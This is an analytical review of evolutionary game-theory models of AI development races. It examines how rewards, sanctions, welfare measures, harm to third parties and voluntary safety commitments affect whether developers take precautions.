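A reward improves on ordinary SAFE behaviour only if its effect is larger than its cost. Punishment has no such requirement.

Han and colleagues' example has a cost of 1.5 and an effect of 3, which lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.44. Two rewarders move at 2.5 steps per round, faster than two UNSAFE developers, and the model gives them no risk of a setback. At a risk of 0.75, the average payoffs are:

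| | against SAFE | against UNSAFE | against a rewarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 51 | 0.6 | 401 |
| UNSAFE | 38.1 | 19.3 | 38.1 |
| Rewarder | 1 | 0.6 | 126 |

The 401 is for an ordinary SAFE developer that meets a rewarder. It accepts the help, moves at 4 steps per round and gives nothing back, so it takes the whole prize. The rewarder moves at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 steps per round, so it goes backwards. This is hard to picture as knowledge sharing, though it could describe a company that gives away so many staff that its own project fails.

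### Rewarders are rare but useful

An ordinary SAFE developer earns more than a rewarder does against either a rewarder or another ordinary SAFE developer, and the same against an UNSAFE one, so rewarders never last. A single ordinary SAFE developer entering a population of rewarders takes it over about 94% of the time, even though this lowers everyone's payoff from 126 to 51.

Rewarders still help, because they replace UNSAFE developers. The population moves in a cycle in which UNSAFE developers take over a SAFE population, rewarders take over the UNSAFE one, and SAFE developers take over the rewarders by free-riding on their help. In the example, a lone rewarder takes over an UNSAFE population about once in 134 attempts, compared with about once in 12,600 for an ordinary SAFE developer. An UNSAFE newcomer takes over a SAFE population only about once in 520 attempts, so SAFE populations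 last longer than UNSAFE ones.

The long-run shares are 79% SAFE, 20% UNSAFE and 0.2% rewarders. Han and colleagues describe rewarders as catalysts because they promote safety while remaining rare themselves. Counting the companies that take part in a reward scheme would therefore miss nearly all of its effect.

This also limits the paper's claim that rewards may speed up development while keeping it safe. Development speeds up only while rewarders are present, because ordinary SAFE developers don't help each other and so advance only one step per round. In the example, rewards make the population safer most of the time but almost never make it faster.

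### Punishment against reward in the dilemma zone

Han and colleagues varied the cost and effect of both incentives. They found that in the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces UNSAFE behaviour at least as much as reward does, except when the incentive costs a lot but has an effect well above its cost. The same calculation as before, at a risk of 0.75, shows both patterns. Without incentives, UNSAFE has a share of 96%.

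| Cost s_α | Effect s_β | UNSAFE share with punishers | UNSAFE share with rewarders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 31% | 20% |

Reward does better in the last row because a sanction can do no more than stop the UNSAFE rival, and an effect of 1.5 already does that. At a cost of 1.5 the punisher has stopped too, so it can't win either. Reward has no such limit, because each extra unit of effect makes a pair of rewarders faster.

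The size of this advantage depends heavily on selection strength and risk. At a selection strength of β = 0.1, the same incentives leave UNSAFE with a long-run share of about 96% with punishers and below 0.1% with rewarders. However, a lone rewarder then converts an UNSAFE population only once in hundreds of millions of attempts, so the long-run share is a poor guide to any period a regulator would care about. If the risk is 0.7 instead and β stays at 0.01, UNSAFE has a share of about 85% with either incentive.

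When punishers and rewarders are both present, punishers displace rewarders. Punishers always play SAFE, so rewarders help them but get no help in return. Han and colleagues report that UNSAFE is then about as common as it is with punishers alone, and they conclude that developers left to themselves are more likely to end up punishing than rewarding.

Rewarders still help. With a cost of 1.5 and an effect of 3, having both rewarders and punishers lowers the UNSAFE share to about 9%, less than with either alone. Rewarders invade a population of UNSAFE developers more often than punishers do, and other SAFE developers then quickly replace the rewarders.

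Han and colleagues recommend strong sanctions for technologies known early to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products. When the risk is unknown, they consider rewards the safer choice, because rewards do no harm in the model if the risk is low. This advice assumes that helping a safe developer go faster does not make its work more dangerous.

### Does faster safe work stay safe?

In the model, a SAFE developer has no risk of a setback at any speed, whether it moves at 1 step per round or 4. The threshold shows how much depends on this. Suppose two rewarders who speed each other up have a setback probability q. Their payoff shrinks by a factor of 1 − q, and the condition becomes

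p_r > 1 − (1 − q)(1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

The reward improves on ordinary SAFE behaviour only if (1 − q)(1 + s_β − s_α) is above 1. In the paper's example, where the pair moves at a speed of 2.5, the benefit disappears once q reaches 0.6. If the reward made the pair only 10% faster, a q of about 0.09 would cancel the benefit. Modest rewards, which are surely more realistic, leave little room for added risk.

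There is good reason to think that speed adds risk even when developers keep up their precautions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the capability level that researchers know how to make safe rises at a fixed rate, whatever the firms do. Once the most capable firm passes that level, the danger grows with the gap between the two. Helping the leader go faster at that point can only add risk, while helping a firm that stays behind the leader does not, because the danger depends on the leader alone.

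In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of speed. In the model, labs divide their computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger of every later system, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance of catastrophe is 75%. Raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers that chance to 54%. A shared limit on capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4%.

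The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions Gan took from a published scenario, so the results illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the real danger. If all the danger came from having powerful systems in use, and none from the jump to a new one, going slower could instead add risk by lengthening the exposure. Even so, the gap between 54% and 4% is a serious challenge to a model in which careful work is equally safe at any speed.

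Rewarding one developer can also change what its competitor does. The race model leaves this out, because a developer that already plays UNSAFE cannot become less safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes it. In that paper's model, developers buy computing power and choose how much to spend on winning and how much on avoiding a disaster. An outside body can make computing power cheaper for one developer. This resembles a reward, but it comes from a third party and the recipient can spend it on either goal.

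In this model, a safety-conscious developer is one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer is much more safety-conscious than its rival, it is better to subsidise that developer than the rival. If that developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious, subsidising it often makes a disaster more likely.

The outcome changes again when a safety-conscious developer is defined as one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Under many settings, it is then better to subsidise the less cautious side. Subsidising the cautious developer pushes its rival to cut corners to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for that. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at selected values but did not prove them in general. But people in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment also turned to UNSAFE when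 they fell behind.

A very large subsidy avoids the problem. As one developer's computing power becomes almost free, its rivals can no longer compete, and it can spend heavily on safety. The promise in OpenAI's Charter is somewhat similar because it removes a competitor and helps the leading project, whereas small favours between labs that keep racing do neither.

Helping a lagging competitor catch up can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states that compete over risky technologies, a moderately hostile state that is behind holds off using the technology unless it catches up with the leader, so helping it catch up could lead it to use the technology.

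The risk a reward adds probably depends on what the helper shares. A better method of safety testing lets a careful developer finish the same checks sooner, which is close to what Han and colleagues assume. But a developer that receives computing power or staff can move them from safety work to making its systems more capable. Even computing power reserved for safety can free up other machines for the race.

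The effect of help also depends on whether it goes to one lab or to all of them. In the race model, a rewarder helps one rival, who may use the help to get ahead. Gan considers a case in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No lab can then gain a lead by going faster, and each slows to the pace the labs would choose together. In practice, Gan notes, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they release.

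## When sanctions suppress beneficial innovation, and what that finding assumes

A punisher that can slow its rival a lot while losing little itself spreads quickly in the dilemma zone. It also spreads in the low-risk innovation zone, where developers would earn more if all were UNSAFE. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, because the sanction makes developers SAFE and lowers their average payoff. The result follows from the model, but it depends on averaging payoffs per round and counting only the developers. Changing either choice greatly shrinks the innovation zone.

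### How a cheap sanction overshoots

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, use a sanction that slows the punisher by 0.3 steps per round and its target by 1. With s = 1.5, the sanction leaves the punisher moving at 0.7 steps per round and its UNSAFE rival at 0.5. The punisher finishes after about 142 rounds, when its rival has completed 72 steps, and takes the whole prize.

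The papers show the outcome in charts. Applying their formulas to the usual example, with a risk of 0.1, gives these average payoffs:

| | against a punisher | against UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 51 | 71.5 |
| UNSAFE | 1.7 | 69.3 |

Against an even mix of the two strategies, the punisher scores 122.5 and the UNSAFE developer 71. With no risk of a setback, the UNSAFE score would rise only to about 79. The punisher is therefore risk-dominant at every level of risk, including levels so low that there is hardly anything to prevent.

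A lone punisher in an UNSAFE population earns 71.5 while its neighbours earn about 69, so they copy it. But as punishers spread, they race each other more often, and two punishers who share the prize earn only 51 each. The payoffs rank as in a prisoner's dilemma, with the punisher as the defector. Each developer gains by switching to punishment, but once all of them have switched, they earn about a quarter less than before.

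At a selection strength of β = 0.01, the population spends about 12% of its time at UNSAFE, compared with nearly all of it without punishers. The average payoff over time falls from 69 to 53. At β = 1, the value used in the 2021 paper, the UNSAFE share is about 1%.

A sanction can cause over-regulation only if it slows the rival more than the punisher. A sanction that slows both equally never lowers the threshold below 1 − 1/s, so its effect does not reach the innovation zone.

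Loss of speed doesn't limit sanctions by an outside body, because the body isn't in the race and SAFE developers don't slow down when it acts. Han and colleagues again found over-regulation when an institution slowed every UNSAFE developer by 1. A slowdown of 0.5 caused less over-regulation but also helped less in the dilemma zone.

### Why rewards do not overshoot

A reward does not slow UNSAFE developers down. At a risk of 0.1, with the reward used earlier (a cost of 1.5 and an effect of 3), a lone rewarder in an UNSAFE population earns 0.6 while the others earn 69.3. Two rewarders who meet earn 126 each, but an UNSAFE developer facing a rewarder earns 137. The population stays UNSAFE almost all the time.

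A much stronger reward could make rewarders risk-dominant even at low risk, but by the reward threshold, this happens only if a pair of rewarders earns at least three times as much as a pair of UNSAFE developers. Any reward strong enough to displace UNSAFE would therefore raise the average payoff, at least at first.

Ordinary SAFE developers would then replace the rewarders by free-riding, and the average would drop to 51. It wouldn't stay there long, because at a risk of 0.1 and β = 0.01, a single UNSAFE newcomer takes over a SAFE population about 58% of the time. Han and colleagues argue that rewards do no harm in the innovation zone because of this sequence, from rewarders to SAFE to UNSAFE.

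### Long races, where detection matters more than speed

In a long race ordinary income counts for more than the prize, so inspections that take it away matter more than slowing a rival. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and a detection probability of 0.5, the average payoffs per round are:

| | against SAFE | against UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 1 | 1.8 |
| UNSAFE | 1.2(1 − p_r) | 1.5(1 − p_r) |

SAFE scores 2.8 against an even mix, while UNSAFE scores at most 2.7, even with no risk of a setback, so imitation favours SAFE at every p_r. But a population of UNSAFE developers earns 1.5(1 − p_r) each, which is more than 1 whenever p_r is below one third. In that range, inspection has made developers too careful by the model's measure.

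Selection favours one strategy over the other less strongly here than in a short race, because the payoffs are so close together. With only these two strategies and β = 0.1, the population spends about 87% of its time at SAFE when the risk is 0.1, and about 63% when the risk is zero.

For any detection probability, a SAFE population earns more than an UNSAFE one if

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − p_fo²)).

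The threshold no longer depends on the speed advantage s, because two equally fast developers split the same income at any speed and so gain nothing collectively by going faster. If nobody inspects, the threshold is 2c/b, or 0.5 in the example.

Developers can be too careful. Copying a rival's last move is risk-dominant over UNSAFE when the risk is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, imitation can lead to safe behaviour although UNSAFE would give a higher payoff. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in a long race may need to promote risk-taking, and that less monitoring can raise the average payoff when the risk is low or moderate. When the risk is high, they find that an intermediate level of monitoring does best.

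"Innovation" also has a narrow meaning in this formula. The only collective benefit of being UNSAFE in a long race is the saved cost of precautions, which the example sets at half of a developer's income. At a detection probability of 0.5, the over-regulation disappears if precautions take no more than a quarter of income (c ≤ 0.5). The papers offer no data on whether real precautions cost more than that.

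### Knowing the time-scale and the risk

Short and long races can call for opposite policies at the same level of risk. At p_r = 0.4, a SAFE population earns more than an UNSAFE one in a short race (51 against 46), but less in a long race with a detection probability of 0.1 (1 against about 1.2). Han and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to establish first whether the race is short or long, which doesn't require knowing when it will end.

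Telling a short race from a long one is harder than it sounds. Han, Santos and colleagues suggest in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that an AI able to do anything humans can do would probably take very long to develop, while self-driving cars safer than the average driver would not. But a race with a big enough prize counts as short however many years it takes, and general human-level AI is the obvious candidate for such a prize.

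Even a regulator who knows the time-scale has to estimate the risk and the speed advantage. The papers connect this problem with the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The dilemma is that people cannot predict a technology's effects well until it is developed and widely used, and by then it is difficult to control. A regulator who wants to punish only in the dilemma zone therefore needs data on risk and speed before they are available.

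The dilemma does not by itself favour waiting. Suppose a regulator thinks the risk in a short race is either 0.1 or 0.6. Making every developer play SAFE gives each a payoff of 51 in both cases. Leaving them alone gives 69.3 if the risk is low and 30.8 if it is high. By this calculation, which is not in the papers, the regulator should hold back only if it is at least 52% sure that the risk is low. The possible losses are nearly equal, so not knowing the risk supports acting about as much as holding back. Waiting would be somewhat more valuable if the regulator could learn more before deciding, but by then control may be impossible.

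A regulator could also try to adjust the strength of enforcement. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model with regulators who slow down the companies they catch acting unsafely. When caught companies were slowed to half the safe speed, a detection rate of about 0.6 came closest to making companies choose SAFE only where that raised their combined payoff. A higher rate over-regulated, making companies choose SAFE even where it lowered their combined payoff. Detection matters in this version of the short race because a caught company loses speed as well as income.

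An unsure regulator can do more harm by starting with a weak rule than by setting none. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, model one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Each invests in safety, and they share the revenue. If a rule sets a low minimum for the second company alone, the first can invest less and rely on the second to make up the difference. The finished product can then be less safe than with no rule.

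Stronger minimum standards that cover both companies can raise safety and increase each company's profits, because each knows the other will contribute. Laufer and colleagues present these effects as possibilities in a stylised model, where the two companies are partners rather than rivals in a race. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that regulators err mainly by doing too much.

### Counting by the race instead of by the round

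All these comparisons use the average payoff per round, which Han and colleagues also call social welfare. This choice has a large effect on the innovation zone. UNSAFE developers finish in two thirds of the time that SAFE developers take, so the same prize gives them 50% more per round.

The following calculation, which is not in the papers, counts the whole race instead. A SAFE developer racing another SAFE one earns 5,000 from the prize and 100 in ordinary income after costs, or 5,100. Two UNSAFE developers earn 5,000 and about 133 each if they avoid a setback. The UNSAFE population is better off only if

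(1 − p_r) × 5,133 > 5,100,

which means a risk below about 0.65%. With averages per round, the limit was about 33%.

At a risk of 0.1, UNSAFE developers earn 4,620 per race, so the cheap sanction that seemed to cut their income by a quarter now raises it by 10%. The argument that sanctions over-regulate a short race depends almost entirely on the value of finishing sooner.

Finishing sooner has some value, for instance to patients waiting for a new drug. The average payoff per round is a better measure for companies that can go straight into another race than for those competing for a lasting monopoly, as is also true when sanctions only delay a winner.

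A middle position is to base the risk limit on how much value a delay destroys. Suppose the SAFE race takes three years and the UNSAFE one takes two. Ignoring ordinary income, the 33% limit is correct if the extra year destroys a third of the prize's value. If it destroys a tenth, UNSAFE is better only below a risk of about 10%. For a race that takes months, the delay would usually destroy less value, so the limit would be even lower, unless there is some special urgency.

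### Counting people outside the race

The average payoff also leaves out everyone who isn't a developer. Users have no payoff in the model, although Han and colleagues name them among those at risk.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, treats harm to third parties as a central problem. It gives the example of AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, where the harm falls on the victims rather than the developer. Companies then have too little reason to invest in safety, and even less when the harm is delayed or hard to trace.

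Adding outsiders to the short race takes one more term. Suppose a disaster wipes out the prize and also costs outsiders λ times the prize. Per round, two SAFE developers produce B/W between them. Two UNSAFE developers produce

(sB/W) × (1 − p_r − λp_r).

SAFE is better when the first amount is larger, which gives

p_r > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + λ).

The new threshold is the old one divided by 1 + λ. The next table combines this change with the one from the previous section to show the risk above which SAFE is the better outcome when s = 1.5. This calculation again goes beyond the papers.

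| Harm to outsiders (λ) | Averaged per round | Counted per race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.65% |
| 1 | 17% | 0.33% |
| 9 | 3.3% | 0.07% |

Imitation still selects SAFE only when the risk is above 78%, because developers do not bear the outsiders' losses. At λ = 9, using per-round averages, the dilemma zone therefore runs from a risk of about 3% to 78%. A sanction that over-regulates at a risk of 10% in the original model would serve its purpose in this one.

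Outsiders also benefit from new technology, and a fair count has to include that. If a successful race brings them benefits worth μ times the prize, the threshold becomes

(1 − 1/s) / (1 + λ/(1 + μ)).

With λ and μ both at 9, it is about 18%. The result depends on the size of a disaster relative to everything society gains from the technology, including the developers' profits. For a faulty consumer product, that ratio may be small and the original zones roughly right, but the innovation zone almost disappears if a disaster is large enough to outweigh everything the technology could bring.

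### What shared setbacks do and do not answer

Han and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in their extended model, where a setback also reduces a SAFE rival's payoff by a fraction γ. The short-race zones stay the same even at γ = 1.

This is a good answer to how developers will behave, but it doesn't settle which outcome is better, because sharing changes payoffs only in races between a SAFE developer and an UNSAFE one. An all-UNSAFE population has no such races, so its average payoff is the same for every value of γ.

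The extended model also assumes that UNSAFE developers don't add to each other's risk, and shared setbacks leave the zones unchanged only if that is true. In the model, an UNSAFE developer keeps its payoff with probability 1 − p_r even when its rival is UNSAFE too. If either of them could independently cause a disaster that ruined both, that probability would be (1 − p_r)². The short-race threshold would then drop from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/√s, or from 33% to 18% in the example. With five such developers, it would be about 8%.

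In long races with no inspections, sharing makes UNSAFE behaviour more common, because precautions protect a developer less when its rival's disaster can hurt it anyway. The risk above which copiers are risk-dominant over UNSAFE rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as γ goes from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement in social welfare, because an UNSAFE population earns more when the risk is below 0.5. Few people outside the industry would agree, since developers take more risks and their disasters harm more widely.

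A different kind of race model also suggests that shared harm is a poor deterrent. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players choose when to deploy a general AI that could cause a catastrophe for all of them. The catastrophe enters every player's payoff but cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so making it larger doesn't slow the race. The fact that developers ignore a shared danger is therefore not evidence that the danger is small, and their payoffs are a poor guide to whether a regulator should step in.

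### How later work treats the welfare measure

Little published work criticises the measure directly, and the closest comes from Han's own collaborators. Bova and colleagues state that they judge what "society prefers" by the sum of the AI companies' payoffs. They recommend modest payments to regulators to avoid over-regulation, except where large harms to outsiders justify putting risk reduction first. By making that exception, they concede the main point, because a regulator cannot tell from the zones alone whether it applies.

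Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge a similar limitation in their 2026 race experiment. They focused on private risk to isolate individual incentives, but note that many real safety failures harm other actors or society at large.

Other work refines the measure by subtracting the cost of the intervention. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) applies this to the prisoner's dilemma and finds that incentives can raise cooperation while lowering the total payoff. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) subtracts an institution's spending and finds cases where neither the cheapest policy nor the one that produces the most cooperation maximises welfare.

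Neither paper models an AI race, but the same accounting would apply to one. Including the cost of enforcement would make sanctions look worse than they do in the original race model, which assigns no cost to enforcement by an institution. Including the effects on outsiders would usually make sanctions look better. The net effect depends on the cost of enforcement and the size of the harm to outsiders, and the race papers estimate neither.

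## 2021–2022: voluntary commitments with penalties for breaking them

Sanctioning every UNSAFE developer can lead to over-regulation when the risk is low, and a regulator can avoid this only by knowing the risk in advance. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (preprint April 2021, published in *Technology in Society* that December), Han and colleagues looked for a rule that works without that knowledge. They proposed sanctioning only developers who promised to play SAFE and then broke the promise.

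### The agreement and the five strategies

Before the race, each of the two developers decides whether it is willing to commit to playing SAFE in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both are willing. If a signatory then plays UNSAFE, the other signatory or an outside body slows it down from the next round on. A developer that refuses to sign can play UNSAFE without penalty.

Committing can also have a cost, ε per round, because signatories give up other options. The calculations below assume that both signatories pay it, and only when the agreement takes effect. The model has five strategies:

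| Strategy | Signs? | If both sign | Otherwise | Sanctions a violator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing committer | yes | SAFE | UNSAFE | yes |
| Lenient committer | yes | SAFE | UNSAFE | no |
| False committer | yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | no |
| Open non-committer | no | – | UNSAFE | no |
| Safe non-committer | no | – | SAFE | no |

Han and colleagues left out some other combinations, such as a false committer who sanctions other false committers. This strategy would do no better than an ordinary false committer against anyone else, and worse against its own kind.

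The whole scheme depends on honest committers playing SAFE only if the other developer also signs, and dropping their precautions as soon as it refuses.

### Why selection follows the developers' collective interest

The paper presents its results as charts. The derivation here is not in it, but explains the main one. Write π(S,S) for what each of two SAFE developers earns and π(U,U) for what each of two UNSAFE developers earns, setbacks included. An honest committer, punishing or lenient, and an open non-committer then earn:

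| | against a committer | against an open non-committer |
|---|---|---|
| Committer | π(S,S) − ε | π(U,U) |
| Open non-committer | π(U,U) | π(U,U) |

Three of the four entries are the same, because a single refusal makes both developers UNSAFE. The committer is risk-dominant if π(S,S) − ε + π(U,U) is greater than 2π(U,U), which simplifies to

π(S,S) − ε > π(U,U).

Apart from the commitment cost, this is the condition for an all-SAFE population to earn more than an all-UNSAFE one. In a short race it becomes p_r > 1 − 1/s, the lower edge of the dilemma zone. The dilemma came from the prize that an UNSAFE developer takes from a SAFE rival. That prize is no longer part of the comparison, because an open non-committer never races a SAFE committer.

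Nobody has to know the risk, p_r, for voluntary commitments to work, because developers copy whichever strategy earns more. In the usual example, two committers who meet earn 51 each. Open non-committers earn 69.3 at a risk of 0.1, so developers copy them, but only 30.8 at a risk of 0.6, where developers copy the committers instead.

Commitments also help safe behaviour get started. A lone committer in a population of open non-committers earns exactly what the others earn, because it plays UNSAFE too. Once there are a few committers, they gain whenever they meet each other. At a risk of 0.75, with β = 0.01 and no commitment cost, a lone committer takes over the population about once in 23 times. The punisher in the earlier model, which played SAFE against everyone, took over about once in 1,200 times.

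### Checking the result against the published charts

Han and colleagues report that open non-committers dominate in the innovation zone and punishing committers in the first part of the dilemma zone, which is what the derivation predicts. They compared an efficient peer sanction, which slows the punisher by 0.3 and the violator by 1, with an inefficient one that slows both by 1. Applying their rules at β = 1, with a commitment cost of 1 per round, gives these long-run shares of UNSAFE behaviour:

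| Risk | Sanction (cost, effect) | Punishers sanction all UNSAFE rivals | Punishers sanction only signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3, 1 | 1% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 1, 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.3, 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 1, 1 | almost 100% | 6% |

Commitments remove the over-regulation that an efficient sanction causes when risk is low, and they leave the dilemma zone about as safe as before. With an inefficient sanction, which causes no over-regulation, they make the dilemma zone much safer.

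In the published charts, safe non-committers are the most common strategy at high risk, which the pairwise test does not predict. Committers exploit safe non-committers by playing UNSAFE against them, so at a risk of 0.9 committers remain risk-dominant unless the commitment cost exceeds about 15 per round. The chart captions do not give the cost. The discrepancy has no practical importance, since a population of either strategy plays SAFE, and at β = 1 a newcomer would need more than 10³⁰⁰ attempts to turn one population into the other.

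### False committers and lenient committers

A false committer signs to get a SAFE opponent and then plays UNSAFE. It still wins the prize against a punishing committer who uses the inefficient sanction, but so slowly that it earns only about 22 when the risk is 0.6. Honest committers earn 51 against each other, so false committers cannot spread among them.

A false committer earns 61 against a lenient committer. Lenient committers can replace punishing ones by chance, as ordinary SAFE developers could replace punishers in the earlier model, and false committers can then invade.

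With the inefficient sanction, once false committers have taken over the population, committers who punish can't replace them directly. A single punisher among them earns about −1, while the false committers earn about 30. But open non-committers can replace the false committers, and honest committers can then replace the non-committers.

How quickly this happens depends on the commitment cost, and a small cost helps. If signing is free, false committers earn exactly as much as open non-committers, so open non-committers can replace them only by luck. The population then spends about two thirds of its time at UNSAFE. With a cost of 1, about 2% of a SAFE developer's income, false committers who meet each other pay for an agreement that brings them nothing. Open non-committers soon displace them, and the share of time spent at UNSAFE falls to 6% at β = 1 and about 25% at β = 0.1. This calculation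 is not in the paper, and the size of the effect depends on exact ties in earnings between strategies, which would never occur among real companies.

A large cost is harmful because it makes honest agreements less attractive. Committers are risk-dominant over open non-committers only when the risk is above 0.35 at a cost of 1, 0.47 at a cost of 10, and 0.60 at a cost of 20.

An efficient sanction largely removes the problem of false committers, because a punishing committer overtakes the violator and wins the prize. A single punishing committer can then invade a population of false committers directly. Han and colleagues conclude that developers who enforce their own agreements need an effective way to punish violators, and suggest damaging violators' public reputations.

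Earlier research on commitments in other games had faced the same two problems. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, notes that players who propose agreements can get rid of false committers by demanding enough compensation for a breach. They also keep an advantage over free-riders who never propose agreements, because proposers cooperate with each other while free-riders defect among themselves.

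### Enforcement by a peer or by an institution

If an institution punishes violators, lenient committers no longer weaken the agreement, since no signatory has to punish anyone. The honest signatory also keeps its full speed. With a slowdown of 1, it finishes in 100 rounds, takes the whole prize and earns about 102, while the false committer earns about 1. When two false committers meet, the institution slows both, whereas under peer enforcement nobody would.

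Han and colleagues found similar results for both forms of enforcement. Commitments removed the over-regulation that institutional sanctions had caused, and a slowdown of 0.5 again worked less well than a slowdown of 1 in the dilemma zone.

A slowdown of 0.5 reduces a false committer to the speed of its SAFE rival, but the false committer keeps the half step it gained in the first round and wins by half a round. A developer who copies its rival's last move loses by the same margin. When the risk is below about 0.5, a lone false committer then earns more than the honest committers around it. An institution therefore has to make violators slower than SAFE developers, not just equally fast.

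Han and colleagues contrast this with *soft law*, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that governments cannot directly enforce. Joining their scheme is voluntary, but participants who break their promise face a penalty. Setting the slowdown to zero would turn the same game into a model of unenforced pledges, because false committers would face no penalty.

### Paying developers to join as well as to comply

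A penalty for breaking an agreement does not affect a developer who never signs it. In *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, Han (2021) asked how an institution should divide a limited budget between getting players to sign and getting signatories to comply.

The game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma instead of a race. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Players first decide whether to sign an agreement to cooperate, and if both do, they share a cost ε. A strategy specifies whether to sign and how to act with and without an agreement, which gives eight strategies. The institution has a budget u per player. It spends a share α on everyone willing to sign, and the rest either on rewarding signatories who cooperate or on punishing those who defect.

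When the whole budget goes to compliance, a budget above 1 makes honest signatories risk-dominant over false ones, whether the institution uses rewards or punishments. But honest signatories must also outdo players who refuse to sign and defect. This requires ε < 2(1 + u) with rewards and ε < 2 with punishments. A larger budget doesn't raise the limit for punishments, because the fines don't apply to players who never sign.

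Spending on participation removes that limit. The payoff tables give the following conditions for honest signatories to be risk-dominant over refusers:

| | Highest commitment cost ε | With u = 2 and α = 0 | With u = 2 and α close to ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish violators | 2(1 + 2αu) | 2 | 6 |
| Reward compliance | 2(1 + u + αu) | 6 | 8 |

The share α can't go above one half in this example, because (1 − α)u has to stay above 1. Above one half, too little money is left for compliance, and false committers take over. Han found the same pattern in the full calculation with all eight strategies. The best share to spend on participation grew with the commitment cost, and spending on participation helped more when the institution punished than when it rewarded.

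Rewards led to more cooperation than punishments in most cases, but not when both the budget and the commitment cost were low. However, the comparison gives both policies the same budget per player rewarded or punished. If all 100 players sign and comply, an institution that rewards them pays all 100, while one that punishes violators pays nothing. Han acknowledges that rewards may become more expensive as compliance spreads.

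A laboratory experiment with people also gives some reason for caution. In *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, fines too small to make cooperation the rational choice still increased it significantly, while rewards alone led only to small improvements. The game differs from Han's, but people may take a fine as a signal that they have done something wrong, and imitation models do not represent this response.

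Less intuitively, occasional mistakes in the decision to sign helped honest signatories. Without mistakes, players who cooperate only under an agreement do exactly as well against each other as unconditional cooperators. Unconditional cooperators can then spread by chance and leave the population open to defectors. When agreements sometimes fail by accident, unconditional cooperators do worse, so fewer of them accumulate.

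### When the agreement leaves out the public

In the race model, developers gain nothing from signing except the benefit of racing a SAFE rival. Selection therefore follows the developers' collective interest, measured by their own payoffs. If developers cared about the total payoff from a race rather than the payoff per round, they would sign at any risk above about 0.65%, and the mechanism would adjust by itself.

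Voluntary commitments do not adjust for harm to other people. In the earlier example, where a disaster does outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, SAFE is the better outcome for society above a risk of about 3%, but developers sign only above 34%. Between those levels, they would refuse to sign and would play UNSAFE without penalty. An efficient sanction on all UNSAFE developers would do better there, so a voluntary scheme that avoids over-regulation can also let developers avoid regulation that the public needs.

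Payments to signatories could close some of this gap. At a risk of 0.1, honest signatories would become risk-dominant over open non-committers if they were paid just over 18 per round plus the commitment cost. That is more than a third of what a SAFE developer earns from the race. The payer would also need to know roughly how large the risk and the harm to outsiders are, which is the information problem that commitments were meant to avoid.

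### Agreements between technology firms

*Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) studied agreements between competing firms where the hard part is deciding who adopts which technology. Whether commitments helped depended on how much the firms gained collectively, how severe the competition was and how the agreement dealt with unequal benefits.

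*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) adds an institution to this game. Two firms choose between a high-profit and a low-profit technology, and each earns less if both choose the same one. Under an agreement, they choose different technologies and the firm with the high-profit one compensates the other. Rewards for compliance produced more coordination than punishments at every budget tested.

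Spending on participation was less useful here than in Han's prisoner's dilemma. With a budget of 1 and a very profitable high technology, moving money from compliance rewards to participation steadily reduced coordination almost to zero. When the institution used punishment instead of rewards, moving money to participation increased coordination slightly up to about a fifth of the budget, then reduced it. An institution with little money should therefore secure compliance first, which is also consistent with the limit on α in the prisoner's dilemma.

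Neither paper is about safety. The firms' problem is easier than reaching a safety agreement in one respect, because their agreement gives them a way to share a gain that both can see, while the gain from a safety agreement is avoiding a disaster.

### Leaving after signing

In the race model, signatories can't withdraw. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a game in which players can sign and then leave, which gives both players a modest fixed payoff. This option made players somewhat more willing to sign, but once signing had even a small cost, most players left and cooperation was close to zero.

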